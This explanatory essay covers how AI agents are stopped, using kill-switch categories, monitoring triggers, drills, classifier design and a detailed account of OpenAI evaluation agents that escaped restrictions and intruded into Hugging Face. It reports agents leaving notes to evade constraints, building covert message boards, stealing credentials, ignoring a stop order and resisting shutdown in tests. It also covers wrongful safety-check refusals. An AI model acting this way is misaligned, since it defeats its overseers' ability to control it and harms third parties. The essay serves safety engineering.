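IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts it. A category 2 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power could start moving again.

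The standard wasn't written for AI agents, but each category has a rough equivalent.

| Category | Machine | Closest equivalent for an agent | Main drawback for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | The operator ends the process and revokes all access at once | Work may be left half done |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | The harness refuses new tool calls, finishes or reverses the current one, then loses its access | It takes longer and needs a working harness |
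| 2 | Stops under control and keeps power | The harness pauses the agent but keeps its session and credentials | The access is still there to misuse |

Cutting the power can be a slow way to stop a machine, and stopping abruptly can be dangerous. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time after the motor loses power, but a motor that brakes the blade can stop it much sooner. In a chemical plant, Perez explains, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so a sudden stop meant to prevent an accident may instead cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Under US workplace safety law, even when a court halts an operation because of imminent danger, the shutdown should be safe and orderly. Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts of its escalators, which brought the steps to rest gradually, within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres),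 so that riders didn't fall.

Killing a software agent partway through a task can leave the work half done. Suppose an agent moves money between two banks by withdrawing it from an account at the first and then depositing it in an account at the second. If an operator kills the process between the two steps, the money is missing from both accounts. If someone restarts the task from the beginning, the agent may withdraw the same amount again. A single database can treat both steps as one transaction that succeeds or fails as a whole, but two separate banks offer no such guarantee. The designer has to decide in advance what the safe state is and how the agent gets there from each point in the task.

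In a controlled stop, the harness should first refuse all new tool calls, so that only the current one can still do harm. If an agent takes a harmful action every two seconds and the harness lets it carry on through a 20-second wind-down, it takes ten more. The operator should also set a time limit and end the process by force when it expires, because a faulty program may never finish cleaning up. If the harness itself may be compromised, the operator can't rely on it to wind anything down. It is then better to cut network access or revoke the agent's credentials immediately, even if someone has to repair half-finished work afterwards.

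### Manual and automatic triggers

A manual shutdown usually follows an alert. In July 2026, monitoring at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, flagged data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all related evaluations after finding that it had proposed a malicious change to a real software project.

OpenAI now limits such a review to 30 minutes from when responders are paged. If they cannot establish by then that a severe alert is false, they pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitoring tools should also alert the teams within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. Up to an hour can therefore pass between detection and the pause, enough time for an agent that takes one harmful action every two seconds to take 1,800.

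Thirty minutes is slow for a computer, but how the rule handles doubt matters more. On 27 June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents in an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't required. If the new rule had applied and the alert had counted as severe, they would have had to pause the run, because the alert was genuine and they could not have shown it to be false.

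The rule still needs someone to answer the page. If everyone is asleep, nobody pauses the activity, even though the alert hasn't been shown to be false. Automation would close this gap. OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and it told two members of the US Congress in September 2026 that its engineers were building the capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

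Whether to wait for a person depends on how likely the alert is to be genuine and on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the alert is genuine, $H$ the harm a genuine fault would do while a person checks, and $C$ the cost of halting a healthy system. Waiting has an expected cost of $pH$, while halting at once has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. An immediate halt is cheaper when

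$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that half an hour of harm would cost $5,000. If pausing one session wastes $50 of work, an automatic pause makes sense even when only 1% of alerts are genuine. If the only available switch halts all of a company's agents at a cost of $100,000, more than 95% of alerts would have to be genuine to justify using it. An operator who can pause a single session can therefore act on weak evidence, while one who can only stop everything tends to wait until the evidence is overwhelming.

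An automatic trigger can only react to what the monitor detects. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each through the monitor ten times. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time, caught 12 only some of the time, and missed 20 every time. Running the monitor repeatedly would help with the 12 it sometimes caught, but probably not with the 20 it always missed. Anthropic designed the attacks for this test, so ordinary faults may be easier to detect.

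OpenAI's monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But the company made this estimate knowing what had happened, and the next incident may look different. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour. Fortune reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this risk and said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their reasoning.

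Like a guardrail that runs in parallel with the agent, OpenAI's automatic monitoring for developers may stop the conversation only after a harmful action has taken effect. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and advises customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

### Six failed stops

Perez describes six scenarios in which a stop fails. He draws them from research and documented incidents, so they illustrate how stops can fail but not how often. Slow transmission of the stop command is not the main problem in any of them.

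In the first scenario, the portfolio sale described earlier, the selling is over before the owner has read the confirmations. The owner would need an automatic limit on trading, set before the first sale, because a faster button would help little.

In the second example, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child, who has no account and doesn't understand the system. The child can see the danger but can't stop the oven, because it has no stop button that anyone present can press. Adding one would be sensible for an oven.

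Letting anyone stop an agent by message would be much riskier. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. A remote stop command needs proof of identity, but the check must be quick enough for an emergency.

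In the third scenario, an agent that allocates a country's energy diverts power to its own computers and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restore the water immediately, because the plants need days to recover. Perez notes that in September 2026 a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. That event had nothing to do with AI, but it shows that a country can lose most of its desalination capacity. Reserve water and a way to run the plants without the agent would matter more than a better kill switch.

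In the fourth, which is the most speculative, a system pursuing its own objective bypasses a safeguard on a dangerous capability, such as one useful for both research and weapons, and causes a catastrophe. Perez argues that the evidence needed to justify a stop may become harder to find as the stakes rise, because a more capable system could avoid actions that people would notice. It might also resist the stop. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so a stop must not depend on the model's cooperation.

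In the fifth scenario, an ordinary assistant drifts from its task one reasonable step at a time. No single step justifies a shutdown, so nobody orders one. Perez cites a study in which a monitor analyzed the pattern of steps and detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At two seconds per step, that gives about seven seconds of warning, enough for an automatic trigger but not for a person to respond. The value of such a monitor also depends on how many harmless sessions it flags.

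The last scenario comes from aviation, where pilots must break off a landing and go around if they approach the runway too fast or off course. They do this in only about 3% of such unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites, even though they have the training, authority and means to do it. Someone watching an AI agent may also decide to let it continue, especially if the work is nearly finished and earlier alarms were false.

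### Stopping an agent through what it reads

A website owner can block a hostile agent's connection, but the agent may return from another address. The owner has no access to the agent's process, its model or most of its credentials. One remaining option is to put text on the page that prompts the agent to stop.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduced the KILLBENCH benchmark to test whether this works. It has 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, cybercrime and the collection of personal data. The researchers worded the requests to get past the models' usual refusals, because the stop signal can't be tested on an agent that has already refused. They also included 250 harmless tasks to measure wrongful stops.

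The tests used four kinds of agent. The first was an ordinary text-based web agent, and the second had instructions from its operator to ignore stop signals on web pages. The third could process images as well as text, and the fourth ran on a model whose safety training had been removed. The first three ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6.

The researchers placed the stop signal on the second page that each agent visited and made sure the agent received it. In real use, an agent might never open that page, or its software might cut the text. The measured stop rates are therefore an upper limit on what a website owner could expect.

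Each harmful run had one of four outcomes. The agent could refuse before seeing the signal, stop on first seeing it, stop after doing part of the harmful task, or never stop. Early refusals say nothing about the signal, so the main measure excludes them:

$$\text{conditional stop rate} = \frac{\text{share that stop on first seeing the signal}}{1 - \text{share that refuse before seeing it}}$$

For example, if 40% of agents refuse at the start and another 30% stop when they see the signal, the conditional rate is 30% divided by 60%, or 50%.

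The researchers compared four kinds of signal: a direct instruction to stop, a string of characters optimised against one model, a legal warning, and a text that an algorithm had refined using several models. None was reliable. Whether an agent stopped depended partly on chance and strongly on the model. The optimised string didn't work well on other models. All four signals also disrupted harmless agents, and the direct instruction stopped them about as readily as it stopped malicious ones.

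A signal that stops every agent may still suit a website that wants no automated visitors, but it would be a poor choice for a shop whose customers send agents to place orders. Lee and colleagues present KILLBENCH as a way to measure progress and do not claim to have a working defence. Even a much better signal would still depend on the model to comply, so an operator who can end the process or revoke credentials has no reason to rely on the signal.

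### How often is the switch itself broken?

A kill switch may go unused for years, and it can break during that time without anyone noticing. Someone may rename a server that the stop command needs to reach, or an administrator's password may expire. Safety engineers call such a fault a hidden failure because people discover it only in a test or an emergency.

Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant average rate $\lambda$, and someone tests the switch at regular intervals of length $T$ and repairs any fault immediately. At a time $t$ after a successful test, the probability that the switch has failed is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. This is close to $\lambda t$ when $\lambda t$ is small. The probability thus rises from zero just after one test to about $\lambda T$ just before the next, and its average is

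$$\text{average unavailability} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With one hidden failure every five years, $\lambda$ is 0.2 per year. If the operator tests the switch once a year, it is unavailable about 10% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.8%. The approximation is poor for long test intervals. With one test every five years, it gives 50%, while the exact average is 37%. Either figure would be unacceptable for an emergency control.

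A second, independent switch helps a lot. If the operator tests both once a year at the same time, the chance that both are broken when needed averages $(\lambda T)^2/3$, or about 1.3%. But two switches are rarely fully independent, since they may use the same login service or network. If one failure in ten disables both switches, the chance rises to about 2%, with roughly half of that due to shared failures. A second button on the same control panel therefore adds much less protection than a separate way to revoke credentials.

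The test also has to find the faults. Suppose a monthly test finds 90% of hidden failures and the rest go unchecked for five years. The detectable failures contribute about 0.75% to average unavailability, and the others contribute about 5%. Testing weekly instead of monthly would barely improve the total. A test that only confirms that the button lights up could miss failures in this way, because it doesn't check whether the sub-agents stop.

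It is questionable to assume a constant failure rate for software. A metal valve corrodes over time, but a software switch usually breaks when someone changes the system, for instance by giving an agent a new tool or moving it to another cloud provider. It makes sense to test the switch after every such change as well as on a fixed schedule.

The formula does not cover deliberate attacks. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state in an emergency. Perez writes that investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut down the plant.

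Designers can make hidden failures visible by requiring a signal for the system to continue. In many process plants, a loss of power or signal automatically moves the process towards its safe state. Short-lived credentials can do the same for an agent. If the agent must renew its access every five minutes, a breakdown of the renewal service stops it within five minutes, and the operator soon notices. Like any fail-closed control, this causes more wrongful stops.

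### A stand-down drill

In a stand-down drill, an organisation halts its working agents and checks that everything has stopped, which tests the people as well as the switch. The organisers first give the agents a realistic task that involves sub-agents, scheduled jobs and a long-running script, in an environment where mistakes do no harm. They then plant an alert without telling the responders when it will come, and record when someone answers it, when someone orders the stop and when each part of the system actually stops.

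The responders' control panel may show only that the halt command was sent. To confirm that the system has stopped, the organisers should look for remaining processes, try the revoked credentials and check the network logs for further traffic. They should also check whether the harness has switched to a second model and whether the midnight job is still in the queue. They should examine the unfinished work to see whether the agent reached the safe state its designers planned.

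In a hypothetical drill, a responder answers the page after 4 minutes and orders the stop 11 minutes later. The main processes end within 40 seconds, and the control panel shows that the agents are off. But one sub-agent on another machine keeps running for another 25 minutes, until its token expires. The full stop therefore takes almost 41 minutes from the alert, although the panel showed the agents as off in less than 16. Better training could shorten the 11-minute decision, but tokens that expire sooner would save more time.

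Some drills should use a false alarm, since otherwise responders may learn to stop everything without checking. Others should take place at night or when the person who normally orders a shutdown is away. The NCSC suggests that organisations first run autonomous agents during office hours, then extend to nights and weekends once their controls have proved effective. A successful night-time drill would be good evidence for taking that step.

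Practice and reminders may also help people use a switch they already have. After the death at the station near Boston, where riders walked past the trapped man without pressing the stop button, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding people to use it. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped another rider, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is only one case, and publicity about the earlier death may have had as much effect as the campaign.

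## How long did it take to stop AI systems in recorded incidents?

In July 2026 Hugging Face took about 58 hours to cut off the OpenAI agents that had broken into its systems. OpenAI, which was running the agents, began halting them eight and a half days after the break-in started and was still finding versions of the model to shut down ten days after that. Both companies published timelines, often precise to the minute, that show how the time was spent.

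### Six weeks of warnings

The agents were in an evaluation of hacking skills, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. They had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they found ways to use it as a message board and a route to the internet.

According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run posted the first message on 12 May, asking whether anyone had a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the package service. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around that time, but the agents kept using the service throughout June.

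Reuters reported some of this before OpenAI did. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai) cites three unnamed people who describe notes with instructions for getting around OpenAI's internal constraints. One of them says that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. OpenAI alleged "several inaccuracies" in the article but did not say what they were. OpenAI later confirmed in its report that agents had left notes for one another.

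Agents gained administrator rights over the package service on 26 June. An alert followed on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The responders had already worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. The leaders responsible for incident response could have ordered a wider halt, but OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July they did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

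The responders had a plausible innocent explanation, since an evaluation that asks models to hack things will set off hacking alarms, and most of those come from the test running normally. But a pause would have caused little disruption, so weak evidence of serious trouble was enough to justify one.

Late on 4 July the agents overloaded the package service and it stopped working. Responders investigated the next day, found the agents' administrator account and took the service offline. Within about five and a half hours of opening the incident, they had removed the shared password, blocked the known weaknesses and got the repaired service running. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the repaired service came online, agents reached the internet again.

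OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about but was still using the model that had found them. That model had trained while the message board and the internet route were available, which may be why its agents looked for both again.

### 58 hours inside Hugging Face

At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned credentials to an agent. At 16:07, agents ran their first command on one of the company's machines. In under 13 hours, they went from one compromised dataset-processing machine to administrative access across several clusters of machines.

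The most damaging step may have come sooner than that. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction, which dates the theft of a credential with administrator rights over several clusters to 22:43 on a Saturday. To prevent that theft, Hugging Face would have had to detect the intrusion, decide what to do and cut the agents off within about 18 hours of the first leak, or less than seven hours after the first command.

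Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from the whole campaign, including two days of preparation on other companies' systems. By noze's count, 7,677 of these took place on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. The pace varied, and not every action did harm. At that average rate, the agents would take about 160 more actions during a 30-minute response and about 4,200 during a 13-hour one.

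Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the attack to a system that uses language models to sort security alerts and connect related ones. But according to noze, the later technical report says that several security tools produced signals during the attack and the system did not raise their priority, so nobody put them together in time. Both accounts can be right if the system connected the alerts late. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem for security chiefs, writes in an article for the training organisation SANS that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation.

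Connecting alerts can help a great deal because several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose an attack is under way in one hour out of every 1,000, and each of three kinds of alert is ten times as likely during an attack as at other times (these figures are invented). One alert raises the odds of an attack from about 1 to 1,000 to about 1 to 100, which is hardly enough to justify an urgent response. If all three occur in the same hour and are independent of one another, the odds are about even, but a company that looks at each alert separately would ignore them all.

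Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access on Monday 13 July. The agents' last recovered action came shortly afterwards, at 14:14 UTC, about 58 hours after the first leak. The company then closed the weaknesses, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Lee writes that it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because responders could not tell scattered pieces of benchmark code from real malware. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day.

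When Hugging Face's staff investigated the attack, they sent its logs to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safety checks wrongly blocked the requests because they looked like attacks. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own servers, and finished in hours an analysis that they say would usually take days. The in-line refusals probably delayed their understanding of the attack more than they delayed its containment.

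The damage to customers' data appears limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary of Hugging Face's timeline that lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. All five were apparently connected with the tests the agents were trying to solve.

### The operator finds out

Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but it couldn't stop them at the source because it did not know whose they were. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it could not say which model was behind it, and the evaluation was still running at OpenAI.

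OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Satter and colleagues' sources, who include the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, say the companies first communicated about the hack around 20 July. They may not have counted a routine customer enquiry. Hugging Face's evidence included the host name of OpenAI's package service, but the companies took three more days to make the connection.

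While investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. By then it was 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended.

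The alert itself had come at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package service. The agents' access then grew while people investigated:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Time since alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 0 | Monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
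| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | Agents solve the hacking task they had been set |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |

Responders began the halt three minutes after the agents solved a task. If someone had been paged at 12:03, OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would have required a pause by 12:33 unless responders could show that the alert was false. That is more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

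Stopping the runs did not remove the agents' accounts or messages. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, ended six of the agents' workloads and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. At 00:55, more than seven hours after the first halts, they deleted the administrator account from the previous afternoon. Later that day OpenAI blocked the evaluation from starting again.

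Shutting down the whole model family took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload that used it and locked away its weights, the files that contain the trained model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had driven most of the intrusion, along with the models derived from it. On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint, a saved version from the same family that was still handling a little traffic. OpenAI reports no harm from this checkpoint.

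A company can only shut down the copies it knows about. Withdrawing a public product may be quicker, as when Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, because customers reach it through services the company controls. Researchers, by contrast, may have many checkpoints running under different names for different experiments. OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task. The tool would probably have made the 19 July halt faster, but it will only find a forgotten checkpoint if someone has labelled the checkpoint correctly or the tool can identify it from its traffic.

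### Detection, decision or propagation?

The incident involved several stops by two organisations, so it has no single stop time. The table assigns each interval to the part of the stop-time formula that seems to account for most of it.

| Interval | Length | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team notices forbidden internet access (about 26 May) to package service going offline (5 July) | about 40 days | Decision |
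| Alert of 27 June to package service going offline | 8 days | Decision |
| First leak at Hugging Face to last recovered action there | 58 hours | Detection, at Hugging Face |
| Last recovered action at Hugging Face to OpenAI's next alert | almost 6 days | Detection, at OpenAI |
| Alert of 19 July to first halts | 5 h 34 min | Decision |
| First halts to model family reported shut down | about 4 days | Propagation |
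| First halts to shutdown of the further checkpoint | about 10 days | Propagation |

Some of these labels are debatable. The five and a half hours on 19 July include time that responders spent working out what the alert meant, which one could call detection. The four days to 23 July include time spent deciding how much to shut down as well as shutting it down. The clock times are also uncertain. The agents first ran commands on a third company's servers on 9 July, at 04:01 according to noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, but at 08:30 according to OpenAI.

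The biggest disagreement is over when OpenAI detected the problem. The first halts came on 19 July, 205 hours after the first leak on 11 July. If OpenAI detected the problem only with the alert of 19 July, detection took 199 of those hours, or 97%, and the obvious remedy is better monitoring. But OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet in late May and had traced suspicious scanning to this evaluation on 27 June, two weeks before the leak. If those events count as detection, OpenAI had enough evidence to act before anyone at Hugging Face was harmed, and the failure was in deciding how to respond.

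The second reading is more convincing for the period before the break-in. OpenAI staff knew that agents were getting past their restrictions, which was reason enough to pause the evaluation and find out how, even though nobody there knew that the agents would attack Hugging Face. For the week after the break-in, detection was the main problem. The agents were still active, and OpenAI learned of the attack only because a different set of actions raised an alert.

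OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, a claim made in retrospect, like its similar one about its reviewer model. If that is correct, the page would have gone out by the early hours of 10 July. Responders who took five and a half hours to begin a halt, as they did on 19 July, would still have begun it well before the breach. But the page would have changed nothing if they had left the run going, as they did after an alert in late June. The 30-minute rule may therefore matter more than the new monitor.

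All three of OpenAI's alerts (27 June, 5 July and 19 July) fell on a weekend, as did most of the intrusion. This could be chance, but agents keep running on weekends, when many of the people who can stop them are off work.

### When the owner is watching

A person working with one agent can detect a problem within seconds and still fail to stop it. A safety researcher saw her agent deleting her email and decided almost at once to stop it, but the agent ignored her order. The stop failed at propagation, because the order reached the agent only as one more message.

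Even a control outside the model would have saved only the messages that were still there. OpenAI's responders had days to prevent the worst of the damage because the agents had to get through several systems. But an agent that already has the password to a mailbox or database can do its damage with its first few commands.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Individual cases like these may be unusual. Perez examined about 1,400 real incidents of AI harm to find out how often someone stopped the system. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, using a protocol fixed in advance. Fixing the protocol makes it harder to adjust the categories to get a striking result, and using two models reduces the risk that one model's biases determine the outcome.

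Of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, about 80% (roughly 970) involved no stop. In some of these, the harm was over before anyone could act, as when a system made one wrong decision about one person, so the figure is not a count of failed kill switches. Perez therefore also asked whether a stop had been possible and, where one was possible but did not happen, what was missing.

For informational, economic and societal harms, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional, meaning that nobody had the power to order a stop or nobody who had it used it. For physical harms and agentic systems, it was mostly technical. This is plausible, because a company can switch off a chatbot that spreads lies about someone, but the victim usually can't make it do so. The owner of an agent that has started work on several machines may have the right to stop it but no single control for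 doing so.

The OpenAI incident only partly fits this pattern. The search for the last checkpoint was a technical problem, and so was Hugging Face's inability to halt agents that ran on someone else's computers. But on 27 June OpenAI had the authority and the means to stop its own evaluation, and lacked a rule for how much evidence was enough to do so. A classification based only on missing authority or technical capacity could leave out such cases, although "institutional" may be broad enough to include them.

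The 80% share of incidents without a stop leaves out roughly 190 incidents. Including them would lower the share to about 69% if someone had stopped the system in all of them, or raise it to about 83% if nobody had stopped it in any.

Using language models to code the reports adds another uncertainty. Two models can agree and both be wrong, particularly since models from different laboratories learn from much of the same text. They can also code only what a report mentions, and a journalist may describe the harm in detail but leave out that the company switched the system off the next day. If reports omitted one stop in five, and the models recorded those incidents as having no stop, a measured stop rate of 20% would mean a true rate of 25%.

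Selection bias probably matters more. A malfunction that someone stops in time often harms nobody and so never becomes a reported incident. In an invented example, 1,000 AI systems malfunction dangerously and operators stop 700 of them before anyone outside notices. The other 300 become public incidents, and in 240 of those nobody stops the system. Nobody stops the system in 80% of reported incidents, then, compared with 24% of all malfunctions. Harm that nobody traces to an AI system also goes unreported, which creates a bias in the other direction.

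Reporting could also distort the comparison between types of harm. An injury caused by a robot may make the news even if a worker hits the emergency stop within a second, while a screening program's unfair decisions may come to light only after they have affected thousands of people. Part of the difference in stopping times between physical and other harms could then come from which cases reach the public.

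## How does in-line refusal work, and how much time does it add?

In-line refusal can happen before anyone notices harm. It can come from the model itself, a classifier that scores the conversation, or a gate that compares each tool call with written rules. Checks based on fixed rules can take less than a millisecond. In one test, a reviewer model that generated explanations for its decisions took about 1.6 seconds per step.

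### When the model itself declines

Developers train models to decline certain requests. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their preferences to adjust the model's weights. If people prefer a refusal to a dangerous answer, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. A refusal trained this way adds no step when the model is in use. For example, an agent that declines to delete a database writes a refusal instead of the tool call.

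The model can use everything in its context, including the user's instructions, earlier steps and earlier tool results, so it may detect that an ordinary command breaks a rule the user set an hour ago. But its decision can vary between attempts, because a model normally chooses each word partly at random. Uchibeke calls this kind of training probabilistic because it shifts behaviour overall without guaranteeing any single output. If a model refuses a certain request 99% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that it complies at least once in 100 attempts is about 63%. A company also can't change what the model refuses without retraining it.

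The model performs this check itself, so anything that misleads the model can also make the check fail. For example, if the model treats hidden instructions on a web page as the user's, it may follow them instead of refusing.

A model that refuses in conversation may still make the corresponding tool call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested whether strengthening the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with declining, could correct this. In models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, the strongest setting that still produced coherent output removed 82–90% of harmless tool calls. None of the three interventions tested brought the unsafe share of tool calls below 50% while the model still used a tool on more than a tenth of prompts. The interventions mostly made the models call tools less often and did little to improve their choice of which calls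 to make.

Results for robots are also poor. Qin and colleagues cite SafeAgentBench, in which the most cautious language-model agent for planning physical tasks rejected only 10% of hazardous tasks. Newer models may do better, but a robot's operator would need evidence of that before relying on the model to refuse hazardous tasks.

### How a classifier stops an exchange

A classifier is a model that scores how likely something is to be harmful. The operator sets a threshold, and the software stops the exchange when the score exceeds it. The classifier can score the user's input, the main model's output as it is generated, or the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word).

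Checking the input can block a request before the main model starts, but the check can't take the answer into account. Checking the output can, and it can stop an answer partway through, although the user may already have read the beginning if the software displays text as the model generates it. Checking activations requires access to the model's internals, so it is mostly an option for the model's provider or someone running an open-weight model.

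A classifier that calculates its score directly, rather than generating a written verdict through random sampling, gives essentially the same score to the same text each time. A user who sends the same request twice may still get different results, because the main model may write a different answer each time. The main model can't change the threshold, but it influences the score because it produces the text and activations that the classifier evaluates.

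### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates artificial training examples from a "constitution", a written description of what to block and allow. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version increased compute use by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The paper also describes how Anthropic redesigned the system in three steps.

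They first replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt on its own, then evaluates the answer together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time. Seeing the prompt makes harmful exchanges easier to recognise, because some answers look harmless by themselves. The change also increased the computation needed by half, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

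To reduce the cost, they built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 paper about monitoring Google's models, traces the idea to work on object detection from 2001. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also cites evidence that a cheap first stage can keep most of the accuracy of the expensive one. In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs one unit per exchange, the average cost is

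$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The first classifier accounts for about 77% of this, so it was the obvious part to replace.

The replacement was a linear probe, a simple formula that reuses the activations the main model has already computed. At each token $t$, it multiplies the activations $a_t$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1:

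$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token could push the probe's score up, so they averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training and used a moving average in operation. Each training conversation also had only one label for the whole exchange. The opening of a harmful conversation may be innocent, but ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring it as harmless, so they gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe's scores for harm were highest.

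In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The software then combines the two scores, $z_{\text{probe}}$ and $z_{\text{classifier}}$:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of −0.25. If the threshold were zero, the exchange would continue even though the probe alone had flagged it. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

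Anthropic tested the systems by asking people to find a method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions, with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals in production traffic |
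|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the previous generation still added 23% to the compute needed to run the main model, the final system would add only about 0.8%. Part of this saving came from an updated second-stage classifier, which alone cut compute by a factor of three, rather than from the cascade or the probe.

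Most of the fall in refusals happened before the redesign. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate versions.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is promising but limited. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the test questions and rewards between some of the rounds. In about 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside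 the programme later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% by running the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is an upper limit on wrongful refusals, since some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous. If refusals were independent and evenly spread, an agent that makes 100 exchanges in a session would have about a 5% chance of at least one refusal. But a biology laboratory would probably see more refusals than a law firm, because the probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

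These classifiers screen conversations for dangerous knowledge. They would not necessarily flag an agent deleting the wrong customer's records, because the delete command has nothing to do with weapons.

### Comparing a tool call with written rules

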